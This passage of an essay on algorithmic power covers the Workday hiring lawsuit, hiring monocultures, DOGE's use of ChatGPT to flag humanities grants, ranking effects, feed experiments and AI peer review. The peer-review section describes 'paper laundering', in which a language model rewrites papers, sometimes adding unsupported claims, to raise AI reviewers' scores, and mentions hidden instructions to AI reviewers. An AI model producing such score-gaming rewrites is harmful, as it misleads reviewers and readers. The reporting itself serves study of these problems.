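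In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on this theory. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. Her reasoning relied heavily on how much of that task the software allegedly performed, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote, and the complaint described the first kind. For example, Mobley said that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

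At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin didn't find that Workday's software rejects people or discriminates. If the evidence shows that employers set firm criteria and the software merely sorted applications by them, Workday's defence will look much stronger.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and allege that they were denied a recommendation. In her view, the main question, whether the system disproportionately affects older applicants, can be answered for all of them together (Holland & Knight, 2025). If a hundred recruiters had rejected these applicants separately, lawyers might have needed to examine each recruiter's reasons, but here the applicants can challenge the one tool they have in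 common.

Workday says the suit has no merit. It has also argued that the federal law on age discrimination protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive notes, but Lin disagreed. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After more than three years, the case hasn't produced a ruling on whether the tools discriminate.

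### How a shared vendor joins many filters into one

Mobley's complaint concerns many employers and one vendor, a combination that can lower an applicant's chance of being shortlisted anywhere. Suppose an applicant applies to twenty companies, each of which shortlists 5% of its applicants. If the companies judge independently and her chance is 5% at each, the probability that at least one shortlists her is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all twenty use the same model with the same cut-off, they all get the same score for her, and her chance of being shortlisted anywhere is 5%.

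Applicants average one shortlisting each whether the twenty companies screen independently or all use the same model. Independent screening spreads the shortlistings over nearly two thirds of the applicants. With a single model, 5% of the applicants make all twenty shortlists and the other 95% make none, although no company has made its own filter stricter.

Researchers call this situation an *algorithmic monoculture*. The largest study of it so far is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities. It uses records from the vendor pymetrics that run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

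Applicants to these employers played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. Playing like current employees was therefore the proxy for being good at the job. Each applicant received a score between 0 and 1. The researchers followed pymetrics's practice of using 0.5 as the cut-off, and on average 41.8% of a position's applicants fell below it.

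Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection. This is an assumption, because they couldn't see what employers did next, but it is a reasonable one when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average.

#### Racial disparities that pooling hides

To spot possible discrimination in hiring, American regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. As a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold, and pymetrics's own researchers had reported a similar result.

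But people apply for particular jobs. If a vendor recommended only men to be doctors and only women to be nurses, its overall rates for men and women could still match. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These figures include a correction for the false alarms that hundreds of tests would produce. Some of the failing positions were popular, so they received about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants.

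If every group had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group for each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The true numbers may be higher, since most applicants didn't state their race.

The disparities don't prove that any employer broke the law, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. But the disparities arose without anyone intending them, even though the games contained no obvious information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built.

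#### Rejected everywhere

Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and of those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. If each position independently rejected half its applicants, which is stricter than pymetrics's average, about 6% of people would be rejected from all four and 0.1% from all ten.

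That comparison is rough, because people who apply to ten positions may choose unusually strict ones. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, built from each position's actual rejection rate. It is in effect the chance that ten different people, each applying to one of the ten positions, would all be rejected. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected everywhere was significantly above this baseline.

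One cause was that employers shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two employers using the same model could get the same score twice. But few people did this. More often, different models scored the same evidence, because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. If an applicant played badly because she was ill, those results would count against her at every pymetrics employer for most of a year.

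For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere matched the independence baseline, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may be distinctive of centralised assessment.

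The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Ten employers that didn't use pymetrics might all reject someone plainly unsuited to the work. Some of the excess probably reflects such differences, but nobody can say how much without a separate measure of applicants' ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

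They also ran an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. The models always give the same result for the same games, so pymetrics could score a random sample of applicants on jobs they had never applied for. It produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person passed at least 52 of the models, or about 11%.

Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also looked at a more realistic range for each person, made up of jobs linked by shared applicants to the ones that person had applied for. Within that range, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing a model only gets an application into the pool that a recruiter might read.

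#### The argument that monoculture changes nothing overall

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether any of this makes applicants worse off as a group. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, 10 people will end up without a job however employers choose, so monoculture affects who those 10 are without changing how many there are. Even when every firm uses the same ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm is still available to the others. The first firm takes the top candidate, the second takes the next, and so on down the list.

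This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture by itself causes unemployment, but it depends on employers working down the list until they have filled every job. An employer with a fixed cut-off may advertise again instead. The more serious problem is that a shared model leaves the same 10 people out of work this year and next year, and if its assessment of them is wrong, no rival employer will discover the error by hiring them. When employers judge applicants independently, someone whom one firm misjudges may do well at the next.

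Privacy International found nearly the opposite problem. When a tool scores the same CV differently each time, a low score is unfair, but the applicant may score higher at the next employer. A perfectly consistent tool repeats its mistake at every company that uses it. Making screening tools more reliable could therefore make a shared vendor's mistakes harder for applicants to escape.

The number of employers that share a vendor is only partly known. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used HireVue by 2023. But two companies can use the same vendor without using the same model. The study's findings also come from a single vendor with an unusual method, and tools that read résumés may behave differently.

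### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In the spring of 2025, American officials used a chatbot to help decide which scholars would lose public money. The money came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and books. Outside experts review each application, an advisory council makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. This account follows *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling in the grant holders' lawsuits.

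In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI and related topics. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created. Both were in their twenties, and neither had ever worked with grants or in the humanities.

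Fox wanted more grants to cut, so he turned to those that the staff had marked as unconnected to DEI. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining why. Fox did not define DEI and later testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term.

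ChatGPT answered yes for a project on how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, on the grounds that this would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox was looking for reasons to cut grants. That is speculation. A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt, since almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to some group of people.

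#### What a "yes" did

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets as "DEI rationales" and combined them with the staff ratings. Cavanaugh confirmed in his testimony that a grant that counted as DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. According to McMahon, DOGE terminated 1,057 grants solely because of their supposed connection to DEI.

ChatGPT's answers seem to have made little difference to whether most grants were cancelled. DOGE's lists named about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. If the counts are comparable, DOGE also cancelled roughly 420 grants without a DEI label, about nine in ten of that group. It treated many grants as suspect simply because the previous administration had awarded them. A "no" from ChatGPT would therefore have given most grants little protection, so a "yes" removed only a small chance of survival.

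The chatbot may have mattered more for the reasons it supplied. It turned a wish to clear out the previous administration's grants into a spreadsheet with an explanation for every project, although nobody had considered the projects individually.

#### Who checked

Fox and Cavanaugh read none of the grant applications. The government couldn't name a case in which Fox had looked at ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

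Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did look at the list. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the explanations, but he could see that some made no sense. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare every grant whose "rationale" showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

Unlike the recruiter in the hiring example, McDonald could see the cases and check the reason given with each output. He also had formal authority over the grants. None of this helped, because in practice he couldn't change the result. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

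One version of the letter gave several general reasons, including the agency's priorities, the President's agenda and an unspecified failure to comply with the grant agreement, but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government's first set of documents for the court also omitted ChatGPT. The facts emerged only after McMahon ordered the government to produce more documents, and it produced about 3,700.

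#### What the court said

McMahon had suspended the terminations in 2025, though she doubted then that the plaintiffs could show DOGE had exceeded its powers. On 7 May 2026, with a fuller record, she ruled for them on every remaining ground. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing people for their viewpoint, and the Fifth by classifying grants by race, religion and sex. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, and that McDonald's signature didn't make DOGE's decision the agency's.

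The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers.

Workday, as the vendor, argues in its defence that employers decide, whereas the government, as the deployer, argued that the tool had decided. If courts accepted both arguments, a company and its vendor could each blame the other, and a rejected applicant would have nobody to sue. Neither argument has succeeded so far, although the one in *Mobley* has not yet been tested against the evidence.

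McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and permanently barred it from enforcing them. Her order doesn't require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The agency has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. When she ruled, the terminations had been in dispute for thirteen months, longer than the entire grant period for several of the scholars who sued.

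## Recommendation and ranking: deciding what people see first

It seems odd to call a ranking an exercise of power, because a ranking forbids nothing. If a travel website lists a hotel in 40th place, any customer who scrolls far enough can still book a room. Unlike the scholars whose grants DOGE terminated, the hotel gets no letter, because nobody has refused it anything.

In the 1960s, political scientists had a similar dispute about town politics. Dahl had studied New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got important proposals adopted and who blocked them. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses people who stop proposals from coming up at all. A citizens' commission in New Haven had never vetoed anything the mayor, Richard Lee, proposed, and Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that Lee might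 have proposed only what he knew the commission would accept.

This is *agenda-setting*, the power to keep a matter from being considered, so nobody has to be overruled. It can work through ordinary rules of procedure. *Two Faces of Power* allows that people who dominate this way may not know it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. Agenda-setting therefore fits a tool without intentions better than Russell's definition of power does.

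The comparison isn't perfect, because an issue that never reaches the town council is absent, whereas the 40th hotel is only hard to find. But a ranking is easier to study, because a website can show the same list in a different order, while nobody can rerun the politics of New Haven with a different commission to find out what Lee would have proposed.

### Shuffling the hotels

A *position effect* is the difference that a place on a list makes, whatever occupies it. It is hard to measure from ordinary records. Hotels at the top of a list get more clicks, but the booking company puts them there because it expects customers to like them. Separating the effect of position from the appeal of the hotels requires showing them in random order.

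Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel company Expedia showed some customers its usual hotel ranking and others the same kind of list in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) uses the data to measure the effect of a hotel's position in the list. Ursu's dissertation, an earlier version of the work, describes 166,036 searches, about a third of them with hotels in random order.

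In the shuffled lists, the top five hotels were on average no better than the rest. Even so, Ursu found that a hotel in the top five was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below 20th place. The advantage was 2.7 points for hotels in places six to ten. These differences are large because customers clicked on only about 4% of the hotels they saw.

When Expedia shuffled its lists, a hotel's position made no difference to whether customers booked it once they had opened its page. Position affected which hotels people looked at, but apparently not what they thought of them. In Expedia's usual ranking, the top hotels also got more bookings per click, because Expedia had put better hotels at the top. Someone with only those records might have wrongly concluded that a high position makes people like a hotel more. One earlier study without shuffled lists estimated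 the effect of a single position at as much as $35, while Ursu estimated it at $1.92 on average.

Customers might click near the top because they assume the best hotels are there, or because they tire of looking further. Expedia sometimes placed an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel in fifth place, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth without changing its rank among the hotels. Ursu found that this lowered the hotel's click rate by about two percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the effort of looking matters even when customers have no new reason to think less of the hotel.

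Expedia released only searches with at least one click and overrepresented those that ended in a booking, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for everyone who visits such a site. The comparison between positions is more reliable because the shuffling was random.

The company in the hiring example could easily run the same test. For a few vacancies, it could shuffle the fifty applications before they reach the recruiter. If she still interviews mostly people from the top of the pile, position is affecting who gets interviewed. The hotel results also suggest making sure she opens all fifty files. If position mainly affects which files she opens, this should remove most of the effect, though a tired recruiter may still judge the last ten differently from the first ten.

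### Thirty inspections for two hundred complaints

Position in a ranking matters much more when there isn't enough for everyone on the list. Suppose a city's housing office receives 200 complaints about unsafe flats each month and can inspect 30. A tool ranks the complaints by predicted danger. Complaint number 31 gets no inspection, even though nobody rejects it. If the office could make 200 visits a month, the ranking would only affect how long a tenant waited, from a day to a few weeks.

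The office may call this a waiting list, but waiting doesn't guarantee a visit. Suppose another 200 complaints of the same kind arrive next month. About 30 of them will outrank complaint number 31, so the person who made it has a fair chance of a visit but can't count on one. About 60 will outrank complaint number 60, and because the same will happen every month after that, the person who made it will almost certainly never get a visit.

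If the office took complaints in order of arrival, it would eventually reach number 60. But a tenant with a collapsing ceiling would wait behind people with dripping taps, and the queue would grow by 170 complaints a month. Hospital triage sorts patients by urgency to prevent that kind of result. Most low-ranked patients still see a doctor the same day, so a low rank means a longer wait. For someone whose heart attack looks like indigestion, that wait could be as bad as being turned away.

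A ranking can also look more precise than it is. Suppose the 200 danger scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 47 complaints will lie within five points of the cutoff between number 30 and number 31. If the tool could easily be wrong by five points, its scores can't reliably show which of those 47 flats are the most dangerous. Yet about 18 of them get an inspector and 29 don't. The office could draw lots for those 18 inspections, which would at least give tenants with indistinguishable scores the same chance.

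The council, not the tool's vendor, created the shortage by paying for only 30 inspections, and so decided how many tenants go without. Whoever chose what the tool predicts decided which tenants those are. The tenant ranked 31st misses out because of both choices. She would get a visit if the council paid for one more inspection or if her score were slightly higher. If the tool ranked flats by the number of previous complaints, a largely different 30 might get visits.

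The landlord's interests are the opposite of the tenant's. If the tool wrongly ranks the building 31st, the landlord escapes an inspection, so he has no reason to report the mistake.

### Two experiments with political feeds

Social media has more posts than anyone has time to read. A *feed* is the stream of posts that a platform shows a user, usually in an order set by an algorithm.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), changed the order of posts in X feeds without the platform's help. In the summer before the 2024 election, they recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 people completed the study. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and could rearrange it before it appeared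 on the screen.

A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, among them hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. In one experiment, the researchers left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved hostile posts lower in the feeds of randomly selected people. In a second experiment, they added hostile posts to some people's feeds.

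Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterwards.

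The experiment that pushed posts down comes closest to testing ranking alone, because people could still find those posts if they scrolled far enough. The other experiment changed which posts were in the feed as well as their order. The researchers couldn't draw on X's whole stock of posts, so they inserted hostile ones that had appeared in other participants' feeds.

Piccardi and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, during the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no evidence that it changed their political attitudes. A chronological feed reorders all posts at once, which could hide the effect of any one kind of post, but a newer experiment suggests another explanation.

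In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately test the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

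Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions to the right, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. People who switched to it became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they hadn't expected such a one-sided result (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

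Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts from conservative activists, and they began following some of those activists. They still followed them after returning to the chronological feed, so they kept seeing their posts. If something similar happened on Facebook, turning off the algorithm there in 2020 would have come too late to undo its effect.

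That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Facebook. The two groups on X had also chosen different settings before the study, so they may differ in how easily a feed influences them. The experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

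The change in priorities is close to what Bachrach and Baratz had in mind. People could still think what they liked about immigration, but the feed made some of them more likely to think politics should be about it. The experiment can't show whether anyone at X wanted this. An algorithm that promotes whatever holds people's attention could produce the same result without anyone choosing a political side.

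### Small effects on millions of people

A two-point change on a 100-point scale will hardly matter to one user but might matter a lot across millions of users. In that case, though, it is unclear who is subject to the power.

Suppose a feed's order makes 1 in 200 of ten million voters switch from one candidate to the other. Those 50,000 switched votes change the gap between the candidates by 100,000. By Dahl's measure, the feed's power over the average voter is 0.005, which is close to zero. These numbers are an illustration, since neither feed experiment measured votes.

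The same average can result from two different situations. The feed might have made every voter slightly more likely to switch, or it might have completely persuaded 50,000 people and had no effect on anyone else. Likewise, in the experiments, an average warming of 2.11 degrees could mean that everyone warmed by about two degrees, or that a tenth of the participants warmed by 21 and the rest didn't change. Nobody can observe the same person's week with both feeds, so the experiments can't identify the people whose feelings changed.

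The election example does involve an identifiable person, though. If the losing candidate would otherwise have won, she lost because of the feed's order. Many tiny effects can add up to power over a particular person when a count or a cut-off turns them into a single result. Without such a result, it is harder to identify anyone the feed has power over. If a feed makes millions of people feel slightly colder towards their political opponents, public life may get worse even though the feed has little power over any one of them.

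The parties on the list are also easy to identify. At the click rates Ursu measured, a hotel in the top five would get about 600 more clicks over 10,000 randomly ordered searches than a similar hotel below 20th place. No single customer's choice matters much to the lower-ranked hotel, but it loses all of those clicks. PsyPost reports that news organisations' posts appeared significantly less often in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A reader may not notice that an article is missing, but the newspaper loses a little of its audience in every feed.

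So a ranking can have a great deal of power over those it ranks even when it has very little over each person who reads it. This is easy to overlook because most discussions of feeds are about their users.

Engin and colleagues, writing about government, argue that some decisions must stay with a human who can answer for them, however good the software becomes. In matters such as bail, welfare and child protection, a person has to take part in each decision. The position of one post in one feed is far too minor to require this. But they argue that millions of such rankings can together narrow what a public knows and debates, and that nobody can delegate responsibility for this either. Someone has to watch the whole pattern and have the authority to correct it, and the failure in such a case is "an absent monitor".

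It seems right to look for a ranking system's effects in the overall pattern of what it shows. A user can't tell from her own feed that news outlets appear less often than they otherwise would, and a successful complaint about one post wouldn't change the pattern. Researchers found it by collecting the feeds of many users. Engin and colleagues point out that a welfare system can disadvantage a group through decisions that each look acceptable, which is the same problem in a setting where each person has more to lose.

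But the argument shifts the question to who is responsible for the total, without showing that a feed has power over each of its users. It also sets no threshold for how much narrowing would require a monitor, and the experiments so far give only a rough idea of how much there is. A public body that could correct what millions of people see would itself have a great deal of agenda-setting power. One that could only measure and publish the pattern would be less dangerous, but it would rely on others to change anything.

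### Scrolling on, or leaving

Most users seldom scroll down, re-sort the list or go elsewhere, though a platform can reply that they are free to. Ursu cites records from a similar travel site on which 67% of searches for Manhattan hotels went no further than the first page, and only 32% involved sorting or filtering.

Still, a ranking has very little power over someone who knows how it orders a list and can re-sort it with one click, even if she never does. This argument is weaker when people don't know there is anything to correct. In the re-ranking experiment, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they had no particular reason to look for the missing posts.

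Leaving an algorithmic feed may also come too late to undo its influence. The X users who switched back to a chronological feed at the researchers' request used the formal freedom that the platform's defenders describe, but they still followed the accounts they had begun to follow while using the algorithmic feed.

The reply hardly works for the parties on the list. The hotel in 40th place can't make customers scroll down to it. It could leave the website, but when Ursu wrote her dissertation, four companies handled 95% of American bookings through online travel agents. The tenant with complaint number 31 has even less choice, because there is only one housing office, and an inspector who reads further down the list still has no visits left to make.

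### A single answer in place of a list

In Ursu's shuffled lists, hotels far down the page still got some clicks. When an AI assistant recommends one hotel instead of showing a list, the other hotels get nothing from that search unless the customer asks for more.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) suggests that language-model agents might become "universal intermediaries" that would stand between a person and everything she does with a computer. He uses "intermediary" to mean anything that carries communication or action between people. Some intermediaries only pass it along, but the systems he is concerned with can monitor these exchanges and change them as they happen, so they partly determine how people relate to each other. He thinks an assistant could let people do things they hadn't known were possible. The same ability would give it a lot of influence over which possibilities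 they hear about.

The customer is then in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. A list lets her judge partly for herself, because it shows information that a single answer leaves out, such as that the second hotel is cheaper and nearer the station.

The assistant may still serve her better. She can tell it that she needs a quiet room and a lift, ask why it chose this hotel and request three alternatives, which is more than most travel sites allow. How much power a single answer has will depend on how often people ask such questions and whether they can check the reasons they get. Lazar also leaves open whether assistants will become universal, since natural language may be an awkward way to operate a computer and security problems may limit what people entrust to them.

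### Something has to come first

No order is neutral, because every list has a top, and a defender of ranking can argue from this that position effects are nobody's fault. Alphabetical order favours the Abbey Hotel over the Windsor, and a chronological feed favours people who post often. Random order gives every hotel the same chance, but it makes customers search more. Ursu found that ranking hotels by what customers are likely to want benefits both the customers and the website.

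This shows that some position effects are unavoidable, but not that any particular order is. The chair of a meeting has to put one item first, and members still care who the chair is. Ursu explains that hotels can bid for certain places in Expedia's list, which the website has to fill but doesn't have to sell.

Lazar's test for justified power requires, among other things, that the power serve good ends. To show that its ranking meets this condition, the housing office could tell tenant number 31 that thirty other flats seemed more likely to injure someone. She might dispute the prediction, but it is the right kind of reason. The office would find it much harder to justify a low rank to her by saying that her complaint was dull to read.

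A platform that ranks posts by how well they hold attention gives a newspaper roughly that reason for its ranking, and may add that any other order would lose users. When Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts down in people's feeds on X, they found no significant change in how long people spent there or how often they shared and liked posts. X could perhaps have done the same at little cost. But a drop in use too small to detect among the study's 1,256 participants could still cost a company with millions of users a lot of money.

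## Evaluation: scores and reviews that set the standard

An evaluation tells people what counts as good work, so they may change their later work to suit it. The rejected applicants in the hiring example didn't fit Dahl's definition of power very well, because they did nothing differently. But an applicant who hears that the tool marks down career gaps may rewrite her CV to hide one. She has then done something she would not otherwise have done, and she may well reach the shortlist. An institution that scores people can therefore have power even over those it never rejects.

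### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

When an institution scores people on a proxy and gives jobs, grades or publications to those with high scores, people put their effort into whatever raises the score most easily.

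Suppose an applicant's score is *s* = *q* + *g*, where *q* is how well she would do the job and *g* is what she gains by writing for the tool. At first, few applicants know how the tool works. If *q* and *g* are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 3 points, quality accounts for 100/(100 + 9), or about 92%, of the variation in scores. Later, some applicants pay for coaching, and the standard deviation of *g* grows to 15. Quality now accounts for 100/(100 + 225), or about 31%. If everyone gained the same amount from coaching, the ranking would stay the same and the coaching would be wasted money.

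The score gains power over applicants as it becomes less meaningful. An applicant with a plain, honest CV now competes with people who have had coaching, so she needs coaching more than before, even if she and the recruiter both think the score mostly measures it.

The law has exceptions. Someone who practises for a typing test gets better at typing, because there is no easier way to raise the score. The danger depends on how far the easiest way to score well differs from doing the work well. In hiring the difference may be large, judging by the high scores ChatGPT's CV got in Privacy International's test.

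### Peer review at AI conferences

Researchers who want to present at a large AI conference submit a paper for other researchers to review. Reviewers write comments and usually give a score, and senior committee members use these to decide which papers to accept.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a conference with so many submissions that it needed a committee of more than 28,000 people. All 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for related work and criticised its own draft. It finished in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

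The organisers limited what these reviews could affect. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers, so its reviews were close to comments that an editor may ignore. But the committee members who decided which papers went on to the second phase could read the reviews, and authors in that phase could respond to them. An author would probably want to answer a mistaken criticism that the people deciding on her paper could read.

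In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper and 55.6% said it had not. People chose whether to respond, and they may not know what influenced them. Every paper got an AI review, so the pilot, unlike the Wisconsin bail trial, had no comparison group and can't show how many acceptances the reviews changed.

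AI reviews that reviewers submit as their own can have a more direct effect, because they come with scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of them as AI-generated. A committee member can discount the score from an AI review, but she has to give it some weight, especially if she doesn't know where it came from.

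*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an earlier study by Russo Latona and colleagues, who estimated that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Papers with such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and the gap was 4.9 points for borderline papers. The AI-assisted reviews were not assigned at random, so other differences between the papers may explain part of the gap.

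#### A better score for 25 cents

Baumann and colleagues also tested how easily authors could adapt to AI reviewers. They gave a language model 60 ICLR papers with their AI reviews and had it rewrite the papers, with no new experiments and nobody checking the result. This "paper laundering", as they call it, cost about $0.25 a paper. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale.

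The rewritten papers contained more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Some of the larger edits added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The papers' abstracts and introductions also became 6.5% more similar to one another, by one measure. Conferences forbid authors to hide instructions to AI reviewers in a paper, but generally let them use AI to improve the writing.

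Some of the increase may be deserved because the new versions are clearer, and it would help to know whether human reviewers would prefer them too. But an invented interpretation makes a paper worse. A gain of 0.45 won't get a bad paper accepted, but it could be enough for a borderline one, and at that price every author has a reason to try it.

Authors may also change what they disclose. From 2027, ICLR requires every submission to include a statement on how its authors used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 150 real submissions, changing only this statement. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings, but there was some evidence that reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement credited an AI agent or an AI author. The study is preliminary and used only one statement for each level of AI use. If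 the penalty is real, authors who relied most on AI will learn to say less about it.

#### What the conferences allow

Conference rules on using language models to write reviews differ widely. According to Baumann and colleagues, ICLR 2026 allowed it, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited it. ICML 2026 let authors choose between a policy that banned reviewers from using language models and one that allowed some assistance. Its organisers put hidden marks in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban they had agreed to. They flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

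Two conferences are now testing AI in peer review in ways that limit the risk. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help. Senior members then judge the reviews without knowing which group each came from. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers, so the AI reviews do not affect the decision.

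### Exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the Covid pandemic. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Except in small groups, the exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced the teachers' grades with grades from a statistical model. The model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, and assigned the grades to students in order of rank. If one student in twenty had usually failed, the lowest-ranked of twenty students could expect to fail, however good her work was.

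About 39% of A-level grades came out lower than the teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the model within days of publishing the results and let students keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. The score had determined the grade, and students couldn't adapt to it because it depended partly on people who had already left the school.

In January 2026, Ofqual called AI promising for training markers and checking quality but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" (Ofqual, 2026). Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* explains that its rules don't allow AI alone to determine a student's mark. The rules would still allow a person to confirm a mark that AI proposed, and the experiments on deference give some reason to worry about how carefully that person would check it.

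#### Essays in Texas

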